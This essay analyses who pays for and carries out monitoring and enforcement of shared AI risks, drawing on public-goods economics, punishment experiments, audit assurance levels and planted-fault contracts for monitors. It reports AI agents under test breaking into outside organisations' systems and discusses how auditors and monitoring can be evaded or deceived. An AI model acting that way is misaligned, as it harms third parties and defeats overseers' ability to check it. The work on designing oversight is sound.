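# Who Supplies Monitoring and Enforcement for Shared AI Risks When the Supplier Has No Stake

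## Monitoring, enforcement and the three kinds of stake

Some of the harms that artificial intelligence could cause would fall on many parties at once, most of whom did not cause them. Pollution and overfishing pose a similar problem. Everyone gains if somebody watches for the danger and stops it, but watching costs money, and whoever does it gets only a small part of the gain. With AI, much of the watching falls to outsiders such as testing organisations, auditors, insurers and foreign governments, and some of them would lose little or nothing if the harm occurred. It is not obvious why those outsiders would do the work, or do it well.

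A developer might sell AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps by running code, browsing and using other software. Several thousand other organisations, including banks, hospitals and code-hosting sites, might run systems that these agents can reach over the internet. If the agents start breaking into those systems to finish their tasks, most of the loss falls on organisations that neither built nor bought the agents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that this has already happened on a smaller scale, with models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic getting into the real systems of outside organisations. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably prevent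 such behaviour.

A *shared risk* is a possible harm whose losses fall on many parties, most of whom did not create it. *Monitoring* means gathering evidence about whether a developer, a deployer (a company that puts a model to use) or an AI agent is creating such a risk. In the example, a monitor might set the agents a hard task inside a mock network and see whether they break out, read the agents' logs from last month, or ask the developer's engineers which alarms they ignored. An *audit* is a structured form of monitoring that checks an organisation's claims or systems against a standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the company behind it. An auditor could verify the claim "Our agents cannot leave the test network"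 and evaluate how good the agents are at breaking into networks.

*Enforcement* means imposing a cost on the party at fault, or stopping what it does. A regulator can fine the developer, a court can award damages, and a cloud provider can cut off the developer's computing power. The monitor and the enforcer are often different parties. A testing organisation that catches the agents breaking out can publish what it found, but it usually has no power to make the developer fix anything. A *third party* is a monitor or enforcer that is neither the party creating the risk nor a particular victim of it. The developer's own safety team is not a third party, and neither is a bank whose servers the agents have entered.

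### Public goods and free-riding

Monitoring the developer comes close to being a public good. Definitions vary, but most of the features in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* come down to two: nobody can supply the good to one person without making it available to others, and one person's enjoyment of it takes nothing from anyone else's. Street lighting and national defence are standard examples. If a tester finds the fault in the agents and the developer repairs it, all the organisations within reach are safer, including those that paid nothing, and the hospital's safety does not reduce the bank's. The tester could sell its report to subscribers only, making the report a "club good", like a theatre performance that people need tickets to see but can enjoy without reducing anyone else's enjoyment. But most of the value is in the repair, which protects subscribers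 and non-subscribers alike.

Free-riding is enjoying a good of this sort while leaving others to provide it. Members are tempted to free-ride when their benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, when contributing costs them more than it brings back, and when their choice hardly affects anyone else's. A bank can decide to keep its money by reasoning that it will be protected anyway if other organisations pay for testing, and that its own contribution would be too small to buy any protection if they don't. David Hume pointed out around 1740 that the size of the group matters. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each knows the project will collapse if he backs out, but a thousand can't because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. The organisations within reach of the agents are like the thousand neighbours, and their failure is called second-order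 free-riding because the good they are failing to buy is the policing of someone else's conduct.

### Harm, verdict and accuracy

An outsider asked to monitor and enforce may have three different things to gain or lose. Its *stake in the harm* is the share of the loss it would bear. A bank that would suffer 1% of the total damage has a stake of 1%, while a small testing organisation with no servers worth attacking has practically none.

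A supplier's *stake in the verdict* is what it gains or loses by reporting one result rather than another, regardless of which is true. A consultancy that hopes to sell the developer other services has such a stake. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small. One that relies on a developer for next year's income has a stake in the verdict even if nobody mentions it. A stake can also bias a supplier against the developer, as with a campaign group that raises more money on alarming findings.

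Its *stake in accuracy* is what it gains by being right and loses by being wrong.

In debates about AI oversight, "independent" usually means only that the evaluator has no stake in the verdict. In September 2026 more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside AI companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: the evaluator should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. Each condition removes a stake in the verdict, but none gives the evaluator a reason to investigate thoroughly. An evaluator that skimmed the logs for an afternoon and passed everything would still meet all of them.

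Brundage and colleagues agree that an auditor's payment should not depend on results, but they doubt that this is enough, since the auditor may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on a favourable report. They also want regulation, liability and market pressure to reward rigour, which amounts to asking for a stake in accuracy. They are interested in insurers because an insurer has a financial stake in estimating the risk accurately.

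A stake in the harm can make a monitor diligent without making it impartial. A bank that would lose heavily from a break-in, but nothing if a regulator kept a harmless product off the market for a year, has strong reason to work hard and some reason to call borderline agents dangerous. The developer has some reason to call them safe, because it wants to start selling. Ideally the monitor would lose from both missed dangers and false alarms, but a monitor that loses from neither is much easier to find. Such a monitor is credible because it has nothing to gain from the verdict, but it may be careless for much the same reason.

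### When a party will monitor

A simple inequality shows how large the incentive has to be. A party monitors when

s·Δ·L + w ≥ c

Here L is the total loss if the harm occurs, Δ is the amount by which monitoring lowers the probability of harm, and s is the share of the loss that this party would bear, so s·Δ·L is the party's own expected saving from monitoring. The term w is whatever the party is paid, or spared, only if it monitors, and c is the cost of monitoring.

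Suppose that break-ins by the agents would cost $10 billion in total, and that a serious testing programme costing $5 million would lower their probability by one percentage point. Testing is then worth $100 million to everyone together, twenty times its cost. A firm that bears 1% of the loss would have to spend $5 million to gain $1 million, and an outsider would gain nothing. With w at zero, no party that bears less than 5% of the loss will do the testing. If 5,000 organisations share the loss equally, testing is worth $20,000 to each. A levy of $1,000 each would cover the full cost, but each organisation would still prefer that the others paid.

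To close the gap, w must be $4 million for the firm with 1% of the loss and the full $5 million for the outsider. The economist Mancur Olson described the general method in 1965. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his "by-product" theory, a group can attach a private benefit to contributing, as when a trade union offers its members discounted insurance, and people who contribute to get that benefit also help produce the public good. For AI monitoring, sources of w could include fees, contracts, a reputation that brings in later work, public budgets and legal penalties that a party avoids by doing its duty. Liability and insurance can supply s instead, by shifting to an outsider part of a loss that others would have borne.

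The inequality is cruder than it looks, partly because Δ depends on more than the quality of the testing. If nobody can make the developer act on a bad result, Δ is close to zero however good the test was, so monitoring without enforcement may be worth very little. Δ also shrinks when somebody else is already monitoring, since a second team will mostly find what the first team found.

A fee counts towards w only if it depends on the quality of the work. Suppose the outsider receives $6 million for delivering a report. A careful report costs it $5 million and a cursory one $500,000, and the buyer cannot tell them apart. The outsider keeps $1 million if it does careful work and $5.5 million if it does cursory work. The fee is large enough to satisfy the inequality on paper, but it gives the outsider no reason to be careful, because the outsider collects it either way. For the outsider to choose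 careful work, that work would have to pay at least $4.5 million more than cursory work, on average, through some reward for being right or penalty for being wrong. In this sense, a stake in accuracy is a kind of w that rewards care.

Motives other than gain are also missing. Many people contribute to public goods out of conscience or to be well thought of, and some nonprofit evaluators presumably exist for these reasons. One could count such motives as part of w. But Hume thought they weaken as the group grows, and experiments cited in the encyclopedia have confirmed this, so it is doubtful that they can be relied on to protect thousands of strangers.

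### From a four-day test to continuous verification

Outside monitoring of AI developers today is often limited. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the case of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

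The far end of the range is more like arms-control inspection. Brundage and colleagues divide the range into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence an audit can justify and how much the auditor still has to take on trust. The costs are their own rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What can still escape it | Rough cost |
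|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its query interface, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed systems, abilities that take skill to draw out | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also samples of training logs, computing records, safety documents, staff across several teams | Problems in areas it did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
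| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models including their internals, any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself, facilities at short notice | Wholly new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

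In the running example, an AAL-1 auditor could report that three weeks of testing found no sign that the agents on sale can carry out a novel cyberattack. It would learn little about an unreleased agent with wider permissions that the developer uses in-house. This gap is serious because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, were internal ones. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when readers take an accurate finding about one part of a company to cover the whole company. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the developer's own tests and checks that customers are getting the model it examined. An AAL-3 auditor also tracks computing power, which would reveal a large secret training run. Only an AAL-4 auditor assumes that the developer will use every chance to cheat.

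Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice at the time as AAL-1. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and thought the two highest levels might become feasible during 2027 if heavy investment began soon. The worked example's $5 million is roughly what a year at those two levels might cost.

Since then some outsiders have gained deeper access, though not always for longer. After the Hugging Face break-in, three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Six days is short even for AAL-1, but an ordinary AAL-1 auditor would not expect to see such records.

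Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August a "double-blind" test of a small Gemini model with several partners, including AVERI, the research institute that Brundage leads. The test ran the model on AVERI's questions inside a hardware-protected environment, so Google could not read the questions and AVERI could not copy the model. MINT Lab reports that the protection added less than 5% to the computing cost, and that the main expense was legal agreements and code review. If that holds for larger models, much of c is the cost of getting two wary organisations to agree, and cheaper computing will not reduce that part.

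Anthropic went furthest in giving evaluators access. In September it announced "embedded" evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that each firm committed at least $1 billion over five years. That is far more than any amount in the table, but the money is meant to build capacity rather than pay for a single audit.

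There are still few suppliers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes outside verification, told NPR that a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide.

- Nonprofit evaluators, such as SecureBio and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), test models and review developers' safety claims.
- Commercial evaluators do similar work as a business, as Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, does at Anthropic.
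- Government institutes test models with public money, and nine countries and the European Union coordinate their methods through the body behind the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).
- Insurers promise to pay for damage that AI systems cause, and so need to know how likely it is before they set a premium.
- AI agents can read other agents' logs in volumes that no human team could manage, though it is far from clear what s or w would mean for one of them.

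## Why outsiders rarely volunteer to monitor or punish

Suppose the 5,000 organisations within reach of the AI agents each agree to pay $1,000 towards testing, and one then refuses. Suing it would cost any of the others perhaps $2,000 in legal fees. Testing is worth twenty times what it costs, so the recovered $1,000 buys about $20,000 of protection. But all 5,000 organisations share that protection, and the one that sued gets only $4 of it, so each would rather leave the lawsuit to somebody else. An outsider with no exposure to the agents would get none of the protection.

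This is second-order free-riding, and Oliver worked out its logic in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980). Olson had relied on private rewards and punishments to overcome free-riding. Oliver replied that somebody has to decide to supply them, and that doing so also provides a public good. A self-interested party will punish only if it gains more from the extra cooperation than it loses by punishing. Price and colleagues (2002) point out that people who cooperate but never punish should then do better than people who do both, which makes it hard to explain how a willingness to punish evolved.

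Oliver thought the problem could be overcome, because punishing others can benefit the punisher even when contributing doesn't. Suppose that one public threat of legal action, costing $15,000 to prepare, would persuade all the other organisations to pay the levy. The organisation that makes the threat gains about $20,000 of protection, so the threat is worth making, even though paying its own $1,000 levy would return only $4. It would gain most by making the threat and then not paying the levy itself. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in enforcing a rule is surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in following it, and concluded that such hypocrisy may help collective action get started. But an outsider gains nothing from other people's compliance, so it doesn't have this incentive to enforce the rule.

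Rewards also cost their supplier more as more organisations cooperate, while punishments cost less. To make the $1,000 levy worth paying, a reward would have to be worth nearly $1,000 to each organisation, and paying all 5,000 that much in cash would use up the levy. A reward that many can share at no extra cost, such as a public list of contributors, avoids this problem. If the supplier threatens to sue instead, it has nobody to sue when everyone pays, but if half refuse, 2,500 lawsuits cost $5 million, as much as the testing itself. Enforcement is therefore cheap while nearly everybody complies and hard to afford once many refuse, which fits Oliver's observation that groups tend to punish unevenly and in cycles.

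### Punishing those who fail to punish

One remedy is to punish the parties that fail to punish. If a cloud provider keeps selling computing power to a developer whose agents break into other people's systems, the provider's customers could switch to another provider. But switching is costly, and each customer would rather the others did it. Someone would then have to punish the customers who stayed, and someone else would have to punish anyone who failed to do so. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, observe that the same problem recurs at each new level. They also reject the assumption that a state or some other institution does the punishing, because it hides the burden of punishing without explaining why anyone takes it on.

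In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer simulation to test two levels of punishment. Each of 20 agents had chances to cheat. An agent that cheated gained 3 points, and every other agent lost 1. An agent that saw the cheating could give up 2 points to make the cheater lose 9. Strategies that scored well left more copies in the next generation. Axelrod concluded that if agents could punish only cheaters, they would mostly stop punishing and cheating would take over. He then added a "metanorm", which let agents also punish, on the same terms, anyone who saw cheating and let it pass. Cheating became rare in all five runs, each 100 generations long.

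Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, reran Axelrod's simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm against cheating nearly always held, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once cheating is rare, the little that remains happens where others are unlikely to see it, and they are just as unlikely to see an agent ignoring it. Agents that punish less then do slightly better, so punishment declines until cheating becomes advantageous again. The norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for non-punishers and the loss to agents who impose it to a tenth, which they thought more realistic. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's findings, so the outcome seems to depend a good deal on details such as how the simulation copies successful strategies.

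AI monitoring could decay in the same way. A developer's most serious lapses may be hard to see from outside, in which case nobody can easily tell whether an evaluator that missed them had looked at all.

In Henrich and Boyd's model, conformity could stop the regress. People copy whoever is doing best, but they also have a slight tendency to copy the majority. Where nearly everyone cooperates, there is seldom anyone to punish, so punishers sacrifice little. Occasions to punish a non-punisher are rarer still, because one person must mistakenly fail to cooperate and another must mistakenly fail to punish them. The advantage of shirking shrinks with every level of punishment until even weak conformity outweighs it, and enforcement at that level then sustains all the levels below.

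The amount of conformity required can be very small. On a scale where 0 means copying only the successful and 1 means copying only the majority, a single level of punishment is stable when conformity is above roughly

e·φ/ρ

where e is the rate at which people fail to cooperate or punish by mistake, φ is the cost of punishing and ρ is the loss it inflicts. If people slip 5% of the time and a punishment costs a third of what it takes away, the threshold is below 0.02. Without any punishment, conformity would have to be above 0.5 to sustain cooperation.

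Because conformity favours whatever the majority already does, it also helps to keep monitoring and punishment rare where most parties do neither. The calculation above starts from a population in which nearly everyone already cooperates and punishes. Outside monitoring of AI developers is far from that condition because there are so few evaluators.

### When one volunteer would be enough

Sometimes a group needs only one member to act. A single good test of the agents may protect everybody, and an organisation with a large enough exposure would pay for it alone if it were sure that nobody else would. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) models this situation. Each of n players can act at a cost c. If at least one does, everybody gets a benefit b, which is larger than c; otherwise everybody gets nothing. A player who expects the others to hold back should act, and gain b − c instead of nothing,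 but one who expects somebody else to act should hold back and collect b for free.

If the players are alike and have no way to agree on who will act, the natural equilibrium is for each to act with some probability. Let q be the probability that a given player abstains. Acting yields b − c for certain. Abstaining yields b unless all n − 1 of the others abstain too, so on average it yields b(1 − q^(n−1)). Players will leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal:

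b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The probability that nobody acts is q multiplied by itself n times:

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the cost of volunteering is a quarter of the benefit (c/b = 0.25), two players each abstain 25% of the time, and nobody acts about 6% of the time. With ten players, each abstains about 86% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 21%. That chance approaches 25% as the group grows further. Adding potential volunteers makes the group less safe because each player becomes so much less likely to act that the extra players don't make up for it. The players also gain nothing on average from being able to free-ride, since each expects b − c, the same as from volunteering.

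Suppose ten large banks would each bear 10% of the $10 billion loss from break-ins. The $5 million testing programme is worth $10 million to each bank, so each would rather pay for it alone than go without it. But with c/b at 0.5, there is a 46% chance that none of them volunteers. If 5,000 organisations share the loss equally instead, b is far smaller than c and nobody volunteers. An outsider's b is zero, so it loses c by acting whatever the others do and, in this model, never volunteers. Adding a hundred outsiders to the ten banks would not make a test any more likely.

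In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as theory predicts. Contrary to theory, larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer. This is somewhat reassuring when every member has something to lose. The dilemma also disappears if everyone knows in advance whose job it is to volunteer. If the other nine banks will certainly not pay for the test, the tenth does best by paying.

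### Do unaffected people pay to punish?

In laboratory experiments, many people pay to punish others even when they have nothing at stake, although the reasoning so far implies that they never should. *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher 2004) describes a game in which one player had 100 points to divide with a second player who had none. A third player, who had 50 points and no interest in the division, could spend points to punish the first, who lost three points for each one spent. About 60% of the third players punished when the first gave away less than half. In another game, two players chose whether to cooperate, and about 46% of third players paid to punish a player who did not cooperate when the other did. The participants were anonymous and met only once, so they could expect nothing in return. However, a single third player's punishment was usually too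 small to make selfishness unprofitable.

Several outsiders might manage to enforce cooperation where one can't, or each might leave the punishing to the others. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, tested this with 254 participants in Newcastle, England, and 262 in Sonipat, India. Two players each had 40 points and could send 16 to the other, which the experimenters tripled. A player whose partner sent the points earned 72 by sending too and 88 by keeping everything. Either one or three outsiders, with 60 points each, could spend up to ten points punishing each player, and each point spent again took three from that player.

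In Newcastle, outsiders punished cheats less often and less heavily when other outsiders were present, though three still punished more in total than one. In Sonipat, outsiders punished less overall, and the presence of others made no clear difference. Some groups of three could fine one another after seeing how each had punished. The Newcastle outsiders fined those who had not punished cheats or had punished cooperators, and this strengthened enforcement enough that cheating a cooperator was no longer profitable. In Sonipat, cheating remained more profitable. Even in Newcastle, the players did not cooperate significantly more. The cooperation rate was 67% with one outsider, 81% with three, and 63% with three who could fine each other.

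Other experimenters have found little second-order punishment. In *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kiyonari and Barclay (2008) ran three experiments in which players could punish and reward each other. Players supported those who rewarded cooperators, but they neither rewarded those who punished cheats nor punished those who failed to punish them. They did not even think better of the punishers. Mathew (2017) suggests that second-order punishment may be hard to detect in societies where central institutions do the punishing and discourage people from doing it themselves. Kamei and colleagues may have prompted some of the fines they observed, since they asked each outsider how much to fine the others in each of 30 situations.

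Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough raised the same doubt about third-party punishment generally in *Do Humans Really Punish Altruistically?* (2013). Experimenters usually give participants an option to punish and little else to do, and often ask them to state in advance what they would do in each possible case. Pedersen and his colleagues ran an experiment without these features, in which victims of unfairness punished the unfair player but witnesses did not. The witnesses mostly felt envy of the unfair player's winnings and little anger at the unfairness. A second experiment suggested that people who only imagine witnessing unfairness overestimate how angry they would be.

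Jillian Jordan, Katherine McAuliffe and David Rand (2016) tested two of these explanations. They varied whether third parties decided in advance and how much money they started with, which affects how much they have to envy. Neither change significantly affected punishment, and the people who punished were angrier, not more envious. Pedersen, William McAuliffe and McCullough (2018) responded with five experiments that used insults instead of unfair divisions of money. Participants punished a stranger who had insulted them and, to a lesser degree, one who had insulted a friend, but they hardly punished at all on behalf of another stranger. The dispute is over how much of the punishment results from the laboratory setup. For AI oversight, the experiments with less prompting seem the better guide, because nobody offers a bystander organisation an inexpensive penalty and asks whether it would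 like to use it.

Outsiders who do punish may benefit from it. In *Third-Party Punishment as a Costly Signal of Trustworthiness* (2016), Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Paul Bloom and Rand had participants decide whether to punish a selfish player and then play a second game, in which a stranger chose how much money to entrust to them. Strangers entrusted more to those who had punished, and the punishers returned more. When participants could show their good character by helping the victim instead, they punished less, and strangers gave punishment less weight.

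An obvious objection to the signalling account is that people also punish in anonymous experiments, where they have nobody to impress. Jordan and Rand replied in 2020 that people bring habits from ordinary life, where somebody is usually watching. They found that even anonymous participants condemned and punished selfishness less when they had another way to show they were trustworthy. Kiyonari and Barclay's participants had a low opinion of punishers, which is harder to reconcile with the signalling account. But those participants were judging members of their own group, and observers tend to think better of punishers who come from outside.

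### Paying for a punisher in advance

Groups can fund punishment together instead of waiting for a volunteer. Toshio Yamagishi tested this in a 1986 experiment, which *An individualistic approach to institution formation* (Ramalingam et al., 2014) lists among the early work on the subject. Members of four-person groups could pay into a fund that fined whoever had contributed least to the shared good. Many did, and a strong enough fine raised contributions. Participants who had scored low on trust contributed less than others when there was no fund, but they gave more than others to the fund, which made them less dependent on the goodwill of strangers.

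A fund also makes second-order free-riders easier to spot. When everybody cooperates, nobody has to punish, so nobody can tell who would be willing to. Payments into a fund are visible even then, and the fund can fine members who don't pay. Karl Sigmund, Hannelore De Silva, Arne Traulsen and Christoph Hauert compared funds with individual punishment in a mathematical model in *Social Learning Promotes Institutions for Governing the Commons* (2010). Funds displaced individual punishment only if they also fined non-payers. Otherwise their members did worse than individual punishers, because they kept paying for enforcement that nobody needed. Experimental results have mostly been consistent with the model. According to Mathew, participants solve the second-order problem more reliably when they pay for one central punisher than when they punish each other.

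*Solitary punishers constrain free-riding* found that allowing one group member to punish raised cooperation as much as allowing everyone to. In *Gun for Hire*, James Andreoni and Laura Gee (2012) let groups hire an enforcer that fined only the lowest contributor, by just enough that this member would have done better by matching the next lowest. Contributions should therefore rise until everyone gives the full amount and there is no one left to fine. Participants chose to pay for the enforcer more than 70% of the time, and it made them between 15% and 40% better off. Most of the gain came from members no longer punishing one another.

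Everyone who paid in these experiments had a stake in the harm, but the enforcer did not need one. This suggests that, for AI risks, the exposed organisations could pay an outsider to do the work. Getting 5,000 organisations to pay voluntarily is much harder than getting four students to, but the organisations may find it easier to agree to compulsory payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this argument to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that everyone does better under a common enforcer than without one. If the only alternative to an enforcer that everyone pays for is no enforcer, nobody can hope to be protected without paying. An organisation that would avoid a voluntary payment of $1,000 should therefore vote for a compulsory one, which buys it $20,000 of protection.

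### From people to organisations

These experiments mostly involve individuals spending small sums. In Kamei and colleagues' study, a point was worth about 25 pence, so the heaviest punishment an outsider could give one player cost £2.50. An organisation considering a $5 million test has to justify the expense to a board, a funder or shareholders, and the experiments are weak evidence about what they would approve.

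Anger probably doesn't carry over well to outside organisations either. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes how anger can solve the problem of who will punish, because people who have been cheated don't stop to consider whether punishing is worth it. An evaluator's staff can be angry too, but a budget process gives them time to consider this, and an outsider usually hasn't been harmed in the first place. The wish to look trustworthy carries over better, since organisations also depend on what others think of them.

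The experiments also leave out two of the main deterrents to outside oversight, the work of finding out who cheated and the risk of retaliation. Kamei and colleagues' outsiders knew for certain who had cheated without having to investigate, whereas an AI evaluator may need months of work and access to internal records to learn as much. We can therefore learn about enforcement from the findings, but very little about whether anyone would volunteer to monitor. An anonymous participant who punishes a stranger and goes home also has no retaliation to fear, but an evaluator that publishes a damaging report may lose access to the developer's next model.

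The results on funds and hired enforcers should transfer best, because they depend more on calculating payoffs than on emotion. A compulsory fee can work on a bank as well as on a student, and a group of companies can see which of them have paid. But Andreoni and Gee's enforcer was an automatic rule that always identified the lowest contributor and imposed the right fine, whereas a human organisation in the same role could do careless work and still collect its fee.

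## Contracts that pay a monitor for real effort

Economists first studied careless monitors inside the firm. In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered people who produce something together. The output doesn't show how much each person did, so each is tempted to free-ride. The firm can hire a monitor and pay the workers according to what the monitor sees, but the monitor can shirk too. Alchian and Demsetz's solution was to let the monitor keep whatever income remains after paying everyone else, so that slack supervision costs the monitor money.

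Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, objects that a monitor that owns the profit pays the workers' wages itself, and so gains by underreporting their work. With a shared AI risk, the developer's profit also excludes the losses of the banks and hospitals that its agents might break into, so an evaluator that owned the profit would be as eager as the developer to start selling. Unless liability or insurance makes the evaluator bear some of those losses, the buyer needs a contract that makes the evaluator careful even though it has no stake in the harm.

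### A question whose answer the buyer already knows

Rahman gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the money in the till every night and tell her whether it matches the bills, because she is too busy to count it herself. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting a match, he will report whichever earns the bonus without opening the till. Earlier economists had recommended flat pay for monitors whose observations nobody else can check. That works only if observing takes no effort, since under flat pay even a little effort is enough reason for Bob to skip the count.

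An AI evaluator is in Bob's position if nobody else knows how carefully it read the logs. A bonus for each dangerous finding would encourage false alarms, while the prospect of repeat business from a satisfied developer rewards the evaluator for reporting no danger.

Ann solves this by taking money from the till herself on some nights without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage, and he then earns it by reporting what he found.

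Contracts of this kind are common. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport baggage inspectors' screens. Government Accountability Office investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the patrols. Police departments in Oakland and New York have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

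### How much the monitor has to earn

Rahman's general version has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Effort costs each of them 1, and the owner can't observe either one's effort. Robinson learns whether Friday worked only if he monitors.

1. The owner privately tells Friday to work, with probability μ, or to shirk.
2. The owner tells Robinson to monitor, with probability σ, but not what Friday's instructions were.
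3. Robinson reports what he saw. When he had instructions to monitor, he earns 1/μ for reporting work if Friday had instructions to work, and 1/(1−μ) for reporting shirking if Friday had instructions to shirk. A report that doesn't match Friday's instructions earns nothing.
4. Friday earns 1/σ if he had instructions to work, Robinson had instructions to monitor, and Robinson reports that he worked.

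With μ at 0.95, Robinson earns about 1.05 for correctly reporting work and 20 for correctly reporting planted shirking. The payments differ because planted shirking is rare. A monitor who always reported work would be right 95% of the time, so equal payments would reward him well for never looking. Under this contract, always reporting work earns him 1 on average (0.95 × 1/0.95), as does always reporting shirking (0.05 × 20). If he looks, he earns 2 on average, and the extra 1 just compensates him for his effort. Slightly higher payments would make him prefer to look.

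Friday can't work all the time, because Robinson would then know he was working without looking and would stop monitoring, after which Friday would stop working. The owner can bring μ, the probability that Friday works, as close to 1 as she likes, but the payment for spotting planted shirking then grows without limit. The planted failure doesn't have to be costly. Rahman suggests that Friday could change the colour of his socks instead, as long as Robinson has to monitor to notice.

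Rahman argues that nobody needs to check how Robinson monitors. If shirking changes the pattern of Robinson's reports, the payments can penalise it. Any other shirking needn't be prevented, because his reports still expose Friday as reliably as before. For example, an evaluator that replaced half its staff with a script would do no harm if the script caught everything the staff caught. For AI audits, this argument depends on the planted faults being hard to tell from real ones, because an evaluator that learned to recognise them could find every one and miss the real faults.

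In the earlier example, a careful audit cost $4.5 million more than a cursory one. A public body that bought such audits could plant a fault in some of the copies it sent out, such as a hidden tendency to leave the test network under rare conditions. If it planted faults in 5% of audits, it would have to pay about $4.7 million for a correct clean report and $90 million for finding a planted fault. If it planted them in half, it would pay $9 million in either case. The average payment is $9 million at both rates, so planting faults more often avoids the $90 million prize without raising the average fee. Frequent planting would be wasteful in a factory, where an idle worker reduces output, but a fault in a copy of a program costs little more than the work of preparing it. The need for very large payments, which Rahman concedes may be unrealistic, should therefore be less of an obstacle in software.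 Planting tests could cost even less when software agents monitor one another.

Real faults complicate this scheme. In the model, Friday follows his instructions, so every failure Robinson sees is planted. An evaluator that found a real fault in an audit without a plant would lose its payment, because the buyer expected a clean report. If one in five of those audits contained a real fault, the buyer would have to raise all the payments by a quarter to keep careful work worthwhile. Paying for any fault the evaluator can demonstrate would be simpler. An outsider can often rerun the test in which an agent broke out, whereas Ann can't rerun Bob's count without doing his job.

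Collusion is harder to deal with. If Friday tells Robinson what his instructions were, Robinson can report correctly without monitoring, and both can be idle. Rahman can adjust the payments so that Friday gains nothing by telling the truth about his instructions, but can't stop Robinson from paying Friday for the information. A developer that helped to plant the faults could likewise reveal them to the evaluator, whose goodwill it might well want. The buyer would do better to plant them after the developer has handed over its copy. If planting faults is impossible, the buyer can send a second team unannounced, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

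The developer also can't run the scheme itself. If Friday owned the firm, he would have to set Robinson's trick questions, and he would gain by disobeying his own instructions, because Robinson's honest report would then be counted as wrong and Friday wouldn't have to pay him. A developer that hired an auditor and planted its own faults could cheat in the same way, so planted tests need a buyer that the developer doesn't control.

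### Keeping the monitor's pay secret

A monitor can also take money to suppress a finding. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, suggest making such bribery more difficult by varying monitors' pay and hiding it from the people they monitor. In their model, an offender gains π from an offence and suffers a penalty k if the monitor reports it. The monitor can destroy the evidence in return for a bribe. The authority discovers a false report with probability q, and the monitor then loses its wage w, so it accepts any bribe above qw. If the offender knows w, it offers just enough, and the authority can deter the offence only by raising w to π/q, where the necessary bribe equals the offender's whole gain.

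Suppose an offence is worth $10 million, the penalty is $20 million, and a false report has an even chance of being discovered. If all monitors are paid equally, each needs a wage of $20 million to deter the offence. But the authority could pay half of them $20 million and the rest nothing, provided offenders can't tell them apart. A small bribe would win over only the unpaid half, so the offender would still face an even chance of the $20 million penalty. A bribe large enough for every monitor would cost the full $10 million. Neither bribe makes the offence profitable, and the average wage falls to $10 million. The best possible spread of wages lowers the average to about $6.1 million.

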